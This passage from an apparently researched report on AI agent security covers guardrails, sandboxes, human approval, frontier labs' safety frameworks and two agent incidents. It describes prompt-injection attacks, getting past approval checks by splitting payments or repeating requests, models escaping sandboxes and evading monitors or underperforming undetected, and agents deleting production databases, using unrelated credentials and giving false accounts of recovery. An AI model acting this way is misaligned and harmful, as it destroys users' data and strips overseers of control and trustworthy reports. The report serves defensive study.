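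Many home-made gates instead list forbidden commands, and these lists are weak. In the *AgentTrust* test, a blocklist of 50 patterns raised no false alarms but missed 88.4% of the dangerous actions. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews a study in which researchers could bypass between 69.0% and 98.6% of 1,709 such lists from GitHub, depending on the type of bypass. A destructive command can be written in too many ways to list them all, so it is safer to list what the agent may do.

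How well a guardrail works depends on how its rules are written. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) built four gates and counted how many of 33 working attacks each would admit. A list of permitted tools admitted 27, simple input checks admitted 18, more careful input checks admitted 6, and permissions tied to the particular task admitted 1. A simple check can fail if, for example, it accepts any address that ends in "example.com", because an attacker can register "badexample.com".

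Aljumaily and colleagues also ran the strictest gate with two small open models. The models attempted the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of the attacks, and the gate let through 1.3% and 7.7%. A warning in the prompt did much less. It reduced how often the smaller model followed the attacker's instructions from 67% to 65%, and the larger model from 86% to 55%. Marking untrusted text and adding a detector cut attack success to 12% for the smaller model and 0% for the larger, so this filtering beat the gate for the larger model. The attacks in this test did not adapt to the defence, which favours filters.

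*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes a system that tries to write these rules automatically. An isolated model reads the user's request and the list of tools, but no outside text, and turns them into permissions for that task. The permissions cover each input and where its value may come from. If a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the permissions allow a payment to the recipient named in that file but not to an account named in another message. A fixed program enforces the permissions, and another isolated model reviews any step they don't cover. On AgentDojo with the model Qwen3-max, the attack success rate fell from 21.2% to zero, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell by 2.0 percentage points.

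ToolFence depends on a trustworthy request, and a support ticket isn't one. The ticket contains the agent's task, but it is also the most dangerous text the agent will read. The company therefore has to decide for itself which steps a support job may include.

### The Agent Control Standard

Microsoft's specification shares its initials with a separate project, the Agent Control Standard, which launched on 27 May 2026. Michael Bargury of Zenity co-created the standard, and OWASP announced its takeover of the project on 2 September. The standard defines how an agent platform communicates with a separate checking program, called a Guardian Agent. A deployer could then keep the same Guardian when switching platforms.

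The standard's first layer, Instrument, consists of hooks. A hook is a point at which the platform pauses, describes what is about to happen and waits for the Guardian's answer. The first version of the Agent Control Standard defines 16 hooks, including ones for the start and end of a session, user messages, tool requests and results, reads and writes to memory, and the launch of subagents. The Guardian can allow the action, deny it, modify it, ask a person or defer the decision. The memory hooks are useful because a gate that checks only tool calls may miss malicious text being written to the agent's memory.

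The Trace layer records each step and decision in formats that companies' existing security-monitoring tools can read. The Inspect layer keeps an "agent bill of materials", a live inventory of the models, tools, data sources and memory stores the agent is using. If someone connects a new tool partway through a session, the inventory can report it and the Guardian can block it.

Much of this is optional. The mandatory core requires hooks for the session, the incoming message, tool requests and results, and the agent's response. It only recommends the memory hooks, and it leaves out Trace and Inspect. The core's tamper-evident log covers only basic information about each step, unless the platform adds an option that makes the log also commit to the contents of each request. A platform can support the standard without the optional parts, so a buyer should ask which parts it supports.

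The Agent Control Standard also sets no rules of its own. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026), written on behalf of Pillar Security, a founding contributor, explains that vendors share the interface and build their own controls behind it. A platform could therefore conform fully while its Guardian approves everything. According to the standard's roadmap, version 0.1 is a public preview and a sample Guardian is planned for version 1, so for now a small company is better off with a gate that already works with its harness.

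### Sandboxes

Many sandboxes use containers started by runc, an open-source program. A container gives a process its own view of the files, network and other processes, but it shares the core of the operating system with the host machine. A flaw in the shared parts can let the process escape the container. In the "Leaky Vessels" flaw, runc left open a reference to a folder on the host, which a specially built container could use to reach the host's files. The maintainers of runc have since fixed this flaw.

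AI models can find such weaknesses themselves. Rashidi describes a benchmark in which capable models found and exploited known kinds of flaws planted in containers. The software around the sandbox has flaws too. Two flaws in Claude Code, both now patched, took effect before the user had confirmed that a project was trustworthy. One let the project's code run, and the other let a malicious project steal the user's keys. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin in 2026, researchers demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and the coding tool Cursor. The rules excluded attacks that only changed what the model wrote.

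Isolation takes fairly little extra time. IsolateGPT, a research system that keeps an agent's third-party components apart, added less than 30% to the running time of most queries. DeltaBox saves and restores a sandbox in a few milliseconds by recording only what has changed, which makes it practical to save a copy before every risky command. But restoring a sandbox can't unsend an email or bring back a deleted table in a cloud database.

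Sandboxes also help when there is no attacker. Rashidi cites a study in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates up to 17.1%. A text filter has nothing to detect in these cases, but a sandbox still limits where the agent can act.

### Keeping instructions apart from data

CaMeL builds on a two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023. Suppose an engineer asks the agent to tell the customer on a certain ticket that the fix is live. The planning model receives only this request, and it writes a short program to fetch the ticket, find the customer's address and send the message. A second, quarantined model reads the ticket and returns the address. It has no tools and can't add steps to the program. If the ticket also contains an instruction to send out the customer table, the instruction has no effect because the planning model never reads the ticket.

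An attacker might still change the data. The ticket could trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong address, and the program would then send the message there. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that, to deal with this, the software running CaMeL's program labels every value with its source and who may read it, then checks the labels against a policy before each tool call. The policy could, for instance, reject any address taken from a ticket's text.

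On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent. Later tests were less favourable. Ma and colleagues compared ten defences and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but on four of five models it also reduced task completion the most. Li and colleagues measured a running-time overhead of 12.95 times for CaMeL, compared with 1.63 times for ToolFence. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL and found that it blocked every attack with its policies on but lost most of its usefulness. With the policies off, many attacks succeeded, so the two-model split evidently isn't enough to stop attacks without good policies.

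*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the CaMeL design to groups of agents, argues that CaMeL will become less of a burden as models get better at planning and coding. This is plausible, since the planning model has to write its program before anyone has looked at the data. But some jobs can't be planned in advance. An engineer tracking down a bug reads a log, notices something odd and decides where to look next, and the support agent has to debug in a similar way. CaMeL would suit the agent's replies to customers much better than its debugging.

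### Human approval

Anthropic's figures for Claude Code are consistent with approval fatigue, the decline in attention as requests pile up. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) adds evidence from 290 public reports of agent misuse. The user's review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved everything automatically, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 the prompt didn't show what mattered. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Such reports leave out cases where a reviewer stopped something harmful, so we can't use them to estimate how often approval works.

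Experienced users seem to change how they supervise. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. This could be sensible, at least while someone is watching. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns tool makers against treating repeated clicks on "allow" as a lasting preference, because the clicks may reflect habit or a deadline. One practitioner in that study refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route.

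An attacker can get past even an alert reviewer by making repeated requests. If a reviewer catches 90% of bad requests and an agent under an attacker's control makes 25 of them, the chance that at least one gets approved is about 93%. Aljumaily and colleagues suggest an approval budget, which automatically denies approval requests after a fixed number in one session but still allows calls that need no approval. With a budget of three requests, the chance that the reviewer approves a bad one falls to 27%.

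The most common advice is to ask for approval only before irreversible acts, which helps if someone has correctly identified them. In tests for *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), splitting a large payment into small ones avoided the approval prompt and succeeded every time until the researchers added a limit on the total. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) discusses other ways to reduce the number of prompts. A person can approve a whole plan at once, which leaves later changes unchecked, or choose "always allow", which quietly expands what the agent may do. A tool can also approve anything that stays inside the sandbox, if the sandbox is configured correctly. Automated review, as in Claude Code's auto mode, leaves the decision to software, which avoids reviewer fatigue but can repeat the same mistake thousands of times.

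A simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues suggests a different use of reviewers' time. Behind the strictest gate, asking a person about the most severe actions added nothing, because the gate had already blocked the bad ones. Asking about less severe actions after the agent had read untrusted text cut the remaining harm by 62%. The reviewer's behaviour was assumed, but it seems right that people are most useful for judging what a fixed rule can't.

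### What fixed limits cost

Deterministic limits are rules that always give the same answer to the same call. The main argument for them is that they don't depend on the model's judgement. If the email tool accepts only the customer's recorded address, even a completely fooled model can't write to anyone else. An engineer can also test the rule in a few minutes, whereas testing a filter means guessing what attackers will write. Chu argues more generally that a control at one layer of an agent system cannot detect an attack confined to another, so a filter on incoming text can't replace a check on actions.

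The main drawback of these rules is that they block legitimate work nobody foresaw. If a customer asks the company to send the answer to a colleague as well, the recipient rule will block it. The template rule also means that a customer with an unusual bug gets a vague reply. Before enforcing the rules, the company can set the gate to warn instead of deny for two weeks and count the legitimate calls it would have stopped. An employee can handle three a day by hand, but 50 a day would mean that the rules need work or that the job doesn't suit an agent with these limits.

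Fixed limits also don't stop an agent from putting harmful content in a permitted action. In Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation, a fully compromised model behind the strictest gate still did something unauthorised in 23% of episodes, by writing a false report or putting a phishing link in an email it was allowed to send. They scored the average harm at only 0.69 out of 10 because their scale rates the tool and ignores the content of the message. A software company whose customers received a phishing link from its own support address would probably rate the harm higher. The 40-person company should therefore filter outgoing replies as well as incoming tickets, and have a person read any reply that contains a link.

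## What do the labs' frameworks require, and are they kept?

The 40-person company can filter its agent's mail and check its tool calls, but it has to take the model as the lab delivers it. The lab decides whether the model is fit to release. Three leading labs have published rules for that decision: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. All three started as if-then rules, under which a dangerous enough capability triggers stronger safeguards. The labs have since come to differ on how firmly those rules bind them, and in September 2026 OpenAI rated one of its models at the top level of its own scale for the first time.

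### How OpenAI decides

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk from it passes five tests. The capability must be measurable and have a plausible route to the harm, and there must be a realistic scenario in which the harm is severe. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it on that scale or at that cost with the tools of 2021. Finally, the harm must either happen immediately or be impossible to remedy once it has begun.

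Three capabilities currently meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking: help with biological and chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, which is the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI keeps a second list of capabilities that it studies but does not yet track. These include long-range autonomy, the ability to complete a long operation such as a cyberattack without human direction, and sandbagging, where a model does worse on a test than it could. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025 because it judged that the risk did not fit the criteria.

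Each tracked capability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and Critical if it opens a route with no precedent. In biology, a model is High if it gives real help to a novice who wants to make a known threat. It is Critical if it can help an expert create a new threat comparable to the worst known biological agents, or if it can carry out the whole process itself once connected to laboratory equipment.

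In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting valuable flaws. It counts as Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws that defenders do not yet know about) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, with no human help. It also counts as Critical if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

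OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model rated High, and tighter security while it develops one. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI promises to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough.

OpenAI's process starts with automated tests. The testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the best available harness, to approximate what a determined attacker could extract. OpenAI treats the scores as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better way to use the same model. Staff submit the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for slower work, such as expert attacks or laboratory studies.

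If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could happen, the protections against each, the evidence that those protections work, and the remaining risk. The group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and recommends release, more testing or stronger protection.

The group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's chief executive, or a delegate, makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk, so the person under the most pressure to launch also decides whether the launch is safe. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group taking part. A board committee can review these decisions, but within the company only the board can reverse them.

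The wording has two weaknesses. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm this rigorously, announce the change, judge that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI had earlier said it would release nothing above "medium" risk, a level that version 2 removed.

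The other weakness is the standard of proof. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, praises the new version's clearer account of how tests and safeguards fit together, but argues that it isn't much of a commitment because OpenAI does not state how sure it has to be that the safeguards work. OpenAI gives no number or test for whether a risk has been "sufficiently" minimised, so nobody can check this the way an engineer can check whether a read-only account can delete a table.

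### What Anthropic replaced

Anthropic's early policy tied each of its safety levels to a set of protections. In the second version, from October 2024, a model that reached a capability threshold had to meet two standards. The security standard was meant to stop thieves from taking the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the deployment standard was meant to stop users from getting dangerous help. Anthropic planned four layers of protection for the deployment standard: different access for different users, classifiers that screen prompts and answers as they appear, slower checks afterwards, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse.

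A rule like this works only if the lab can tell whether its condition has been met. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding this harder for its threshold on a model's ability to automate AI research. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out took more subjective judgement than it liked. It therefore published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work, although the policy did not strictly require one.

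Two weeks later, version 3 made such documents central to the policy. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which quantify the risk across all its deployed models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with detailed goals for its safety work. This approach makes sense when tests rarely give a clear yes or no, because a lab that has to explain its whole case reveals more of its reasoning than one that just announces that a model is below a threshold.

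The Roadmap is less informative so far. By April, Anthropic had met two of its goals: launching a set of ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on how different data-retention policies could improve its safeguards. Both are useful steps, but neither makes a model safer. Anthropic has replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for the projects.

Version 3.2, also from April, strengthened outside review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold Anthropic to its public mission, can now ask for an external review of a Risk Report and must receive regular briefings. Anthropic still selects the reviewers, but the Trust must now approve them.

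Small changes of wording can matter as much as these. Version 3 of Anthropic's framework set one threshold at the point where AI compresses two years of progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the pace of AI progress as a whole or doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant the first. That threshold will probably be reached later, because progress also depends on computing power, so researchers would probably become twice as productive well before AI as a whole advanced twice as fast.

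### The pause that Anthropic gave up

The first policy required Anthropic to stop training more powerful models if its protections fell behind. Version 3 removed that obligation, the most disputed change in the policy's history. In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is right, even if the policy does not require one, but any company is free to do that.

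Anthropic argued mainly that if a careful lab stops while the others carry on, the labs with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to study and influence the most capable models. It also argued that no single company could provide on its own some of the protections Anthropic had foreseen for later levels. Version 3 therefore separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

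This argument has some merit, since a pause by one lab does little good if a rival releases a similar model a month later with worse safeguards. But anyone could have foreseen competition in 2023, and the reason to make a promise in advance is that keeping it may become difficult. If Anthropic can withdraw the promise when that happens, outsiders should not have relied on it.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI suspended some of its most important training for two weeks, without waiting for its rivals, and still released its new model in early September. So a lab can withstand a short, partial pause, but it's unclear whether one could withstand the open-ended pause in Anthropic's first policy, which might have lasted until somebody solved a hard research problem.

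Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as having swapped roles. Days before OpenAI announced its slowdown, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. That judgement may well have been right, but under version 3 Anthropic makes it case by case, where it once had a rule.

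### Google DeepMind's levels, and the three side by side

Google DeepMind builds its framework around critical capability levels, the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without protective measures. The third version, from September 2025, covers misuse for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, as well as models that could greatly speed up AI research. Its approach to models that might learn to undermine human control is more exploratory.

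The lab runs early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a level. If a model does reach one, staff prepare a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the model is safe enough for a stated use. A governance body inside the company must accept the safety case before release. The framework's third version extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that could accelerate AI research. The framework treats security against theft of the weights separately and recommends stronger protection for more dangerous levels.

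| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version described | 2 (April 2025) | 3.3 (May 2026) | 3 (September 2025) |
| Harm that counts | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, as examples in the first version | "Severe" harm, with no figure |
| Main trigger | High and Critical thresholds | Capability thresholds, within an assessment of all deployed models | Critical capability levels |
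| Main documents | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report | Risk Report and Frontier Safety Roadmap | Safety case |
| What follows from a dangerous result | Safeguards before release at High and during development at Critical | A published account of the risk; a pause is optional | An accepted safety case before release, and before some internal use |

OpenAI's framework is the most rule-like of the three, since it specifies a point at which development must stop. Anthropic now relies mostly on disclosure, and Google DeepMind relies on an internal review of a written argument. All three leave the final decision to the company that built the model.

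### Where the support agent's failures fall

Suppose the support agent deletes the customer database and the company, worth $20 million, goes out of business. Fifty such failures would add up to a loss of $1 billion, and 10,000 to a loss of $200 billion, about the least that "hundreds of billions" can mean.

The deletion would fail OpenAI's novelty test as well as its severity test. An engineer running the wrong script could have deleted the same database in 2021. A malicious ticket that makes the agent send out customer records comes closer to being new, but the harm is still far too small to meet the severity test.

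The labs may still work to prevent such failures. OpenAI states that its wider safety work covers many harms below the severe level, and some of that work helps the company directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of attacks the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% on the company's own tests of prompt injection (instructions hidden in outside material), so the failure rate fell about eighteenfold. But prompt injection is not a tracked category, so a poor score would not by itself have triggered the High or Critical rules.

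Small losses in individual deployments can add up to severe harm when thousands of deployers use the same model. If an update made an agent prone to deleting databases, and it deleted them at 10,000 companies in one week, the total harm could be severe even if each company lost little. However, a risk must stem from a dangerous capability to qualify as a tracked category, and deleting a table takes very little capability. Limits in each deployment, such as a read-only account, would do more to prevent this harm than a capability threshold.

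### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's release of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 was the first serious test of how its rules were worded. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity, the first launch to get that rating, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. The rating was cautious, and the dispute was over what it required OpenAI to do.

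The framework calls for safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses a High cyber model at large scale internally. A misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of leaving those safeguards out. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that the safeguards were needed only if high cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and that the model had not demonstrated such autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

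The framework includes the condition about autonomy in its description of the risk, but not in the list of required safeguards beside it. On a plain reading, the Midas Project has the better case, since a requirement normally applies as written, but OpenAI can fairly argue that a safeguard should match the risk it is meant to address.

The wording may matter less than it seems, though. OpenAI accepts several arguments that it is protected against a misaligned model, and one is that the model cannot carry out long tasks autonomously. So even on the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could have met the requirement by showing this. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and expert judgement. The Midas Project also pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for autonomous work.

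OpenAI therefore treated its uncertainty about cybersecurity and autonomy differently. It assumed the model was High in cybersecurity when it could not tell, but when it could not tell for certain whether the model was autonomous, it assumed the model was not, which spared OpenAI extra work before launch.

Five months later, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Several experts quoted in Nolan's July 2026 report for Fortune thought the models met the Critical threshold on a plain reading. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed but saw room for dispute, because the threshold mentions exploits "of all severity levels" and it wasn't clear that the flaws used in the attack were serious enough. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the rating and said a review was under way.

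### The first model at Critical

Astra, a newer model that had no part in the Hugging Face incident, was the clearer test. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including chain-of-thought monitoring, the automated reading of a model's written reasoning for signs of harmful or unauthorised plans.

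OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) shows some of what the company gave up for safety while in a race with other labs. By 18 August, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and many Astra jobs were waiting for more secure environments. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI said it slowed down because of the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence that Astra might be Critical.

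The formal rating came on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests in which the model broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host machine. The model also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. These results largely resolve Johnston's doubt about severity. OpenAI could still have argued that one browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems, but it did not.

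OpenAI released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning. It had concluded that the safeguards reduced the risk enough, and it published much of the evidence. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, the older model without its usual safeguards went after forbidden targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. At first, OpenAI also limited the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

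This evidence supports a large improvement, but it less clearly supports "sufficiently". The model refused 91.5% of deliberately difficult prompts, which leaves the classifiers and monitors behind it to catch the other 8.5%. In a revision of the system card six days after the release, OpenAI stressed that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

One of the layers, monitoring, had also become weaker. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to underperform without being caught, it succeeded, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI responds that it had told the model to evade monitoring in most of these cases, and that Astra breaks safety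 restrictions less often than its predecessor. The case for release therefore depends more on Astra behaving well than on OpenAI's ability to catch misbehavior.

Whether OpenAI kept its own rule depends on how one reads "halt further development". OpenAI stopped only the work that did not meet the new controls. On a strict reading, it had promised to halt all of the work until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. On a generous reading, work that met the new controls could continue because OpenAI specified them on the day it gave the warning. Version 2 doesn't resolve this, because it gives detailed security practices and sample safeguards for High but not for Critical.

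OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it didn't manage to. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in mid-August that the rewrite was in progress, and two weeks later OpenAI rated Astra with the existing thresholds. At the end of September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new training practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out procedures for research, internal use and release.

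The Astra episode is still the best evidence that these frameworks can change what a lab does. OpenAI found a danger, applied a label it had chosen years earlier, and accepted delays, though partly because of the Hugging Face incident. But it also wrote the missing standard during the delay and then decided that the model had met it.

The release also affects the support company, because OpenAI now monitors Astra for misalignment whenever outside customers use it with tools. If the monitor flags an action in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review it. If the customer uses the API, as a company with its own support agent probably would, the task stops. OpenAI warns that this will sometimes happen to legitimate work, including long-running jobs, so the company needs someone to notice when a ticket has stalled.

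### Breaking a rule and changing it

Anthropic has had fewer public disputes over single releases, but has revised its policy more often. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and that in one area it had not designed the tests to provide the policy's safety margin. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk at most to its models' safety, which seems fair for the delay. The weak tests are more worrying, because they could lead a lab to conclude wrongly that a model is below a threshold.

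Anthropic has several times changed requirements that were hard to meet. When tests ran late, it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, for the decent reason that rushed tests are worse. In May 2025 it narrowed its security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it dropped the obligation to pause. Other revisions made the framework stricter, such as the thresholds added in March 2025 and the Trust's powers over external review.

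The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues more broadly that companies seem to set aside commitments that conflict with releasing a model. The group's work is tracking violations, so it is more likely to notice broken promises than kept ones. OpenAI did delay Astra, which is a partial counterexample. The group also complains that companies write the standards by which others judge them. This is hard to dispute, since Anthropic has issued eight versions of its policy in less than three years.

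### What outsiders found

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. The median score was 18%. A company that matched the best existing framework on each criterion would have scored 52%.

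The gap between those two figures is the most useful result, because it shows that the typical company could nearly triple its score by adopting what competitors had already put in writing. Even the composite would miss nearly half the marks on these criteria. Low scores are partly to be expected, since the criteria come from industries with decades of accident data, which AI labs don't have. The study also graded only documents, so a lab could score well with a policy it ignored, or badly while taking precautions it had never written down.

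In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report, examining the claim that, as of July 2026, Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, mostly because it judged the models not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

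METR thought the report was far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was worse than the published evidence suggested.

This counts both for and against version 3. Anthropic published a detailed claim, and METR, an informed outsider, could examine it, see private evidence and disagree in public about the reasons. A bare announcement that a model was below a threshold would have given METR less to examine. But reassurance based on models' limited capabilities stops holding as they improve. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy, but seventeen months later it could no longer say this about cyberattacks.

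### What the law makes binding

Part of this became mandatory in California in January 2026. The state's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids misleading statements about whether they do. Nolan reported in February that it covers catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Penalties can reach millions of dollars. The Midas Project made its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex under this law, and the state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

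California's law largely lets companies decide what their frameworks contain. Johnston said the law sets a low floor, since a developer only has to adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and follow it, and can change it as needed. The law makes it riskier to break a commitment quietly, but Anthropic could still drop its pause commitment after the law took effect by publishing a new version of its framework.

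The European Union's AI Act has required leading developers to have such a policy since August 2025, and its code of practice for general-purpose models has some influence on what the policy covers. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the Californian and European rules. Its list of risks includes harmful manipulation and loss of control alongside cyberattacks and weapons. OpenAI had earlier removed persuasion from its other published framework. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers to monitor for it after release.

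OpenAI (2026) published this second framework on 28 May and named it as the one that California's law requires. Its bar for harm is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, which is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's. Its highest cyber tier has almost the same wording as the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold, but it doesn't require OpenAI to halt development. The framework mainly covers models that OpenAI has released, and it covers internal use only in some cases where a model might get around oversight.

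It is therefore unclear whether the halt at Critical is enforceable. OpenAI says the two frameworks together set out its practices, so a regulator might argue that both count as its legal framework. OpenAI could reply that it has told California which document is its legal framework, and that the Preparedness Framework contains voluntary steps beyond what the law requires. It might still be unlawful for OpenAI to falsely claim in public that it had followed those steps.

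## What has gone wrong in ordinary deployments, and what would have caught it?

The labs' frameworks deal with harm on the scale of thousands of deaths. The accidents reported by ordinary businesses are far smaller, and in many of them an agent deleted data that nobody had asked it to touch. Two of these accidents, at Replit in July 2025 and PocketOS in April 2026, are unusually well documented because the people involved wrote about them at length, though their accounts disagree on some points.

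### Replit

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, spent nine days using Replit to build an app for SaaStr's members. During a code freeze, when the agent was supposed to change nothing, it deleted the live database. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, and the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters not to make changes.

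heise's *Artificial intelligence* reported that the agent could reach the live data because Replit then used one database for previews, testing and the finished product. When some database queries came back empty, the agent responded with destructive commands. Lemkin suspected the loss when he returned to the project. The agent confirmed it and told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. By 19 July, he had found that the rollback worked. The Stack noted that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes.

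According to SaaStr's account, the agent tried to conceal the deletion, but it also had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so its false answer about the rollback may have been a guess. Some retellings say the agent invented records to hide the deletion. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025), which follows Lemkin's posts in order, treats the invented data as a separate problem. Lemkin was already complaining about fake data and fake reports before he discovered the deletion. He also told people the app was only a demo, though it contained real data and he had lost about 100 hours of work.

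Of the short checklists, Walied's has the closest item: an agent should have read-only access to live databases or need approval to change them. This would have prevented the deletion. But Lemkin, who isn't a developer, didn't know that Replit had set up his test and live databases as one, so only Replit was in a good position to apply the control. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, soon announced automatic separation of the two databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode. Separating the databases deals with the cause. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze, and anyone who rents an agent platform should ask the vendor how it enforces one.

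### PocketOS

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent found a mismatch in its credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume that held the live database at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

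The agent's own credentials had not worked, so it searched for others and found a token in an unrelated file. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the company had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes. The agent deleted the database in nine seconds, and the backups Crane could see disappeared with it. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and rebuilt what it could from payment records, calendars and emails.

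Railway's later account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reports that Railway has since recovered all the data. Crane had written earlier that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could. Crane also believed that Railway kept its backups only in the deleted volume, but Abdelwahab describes separate off-site copies and explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable to the customer.

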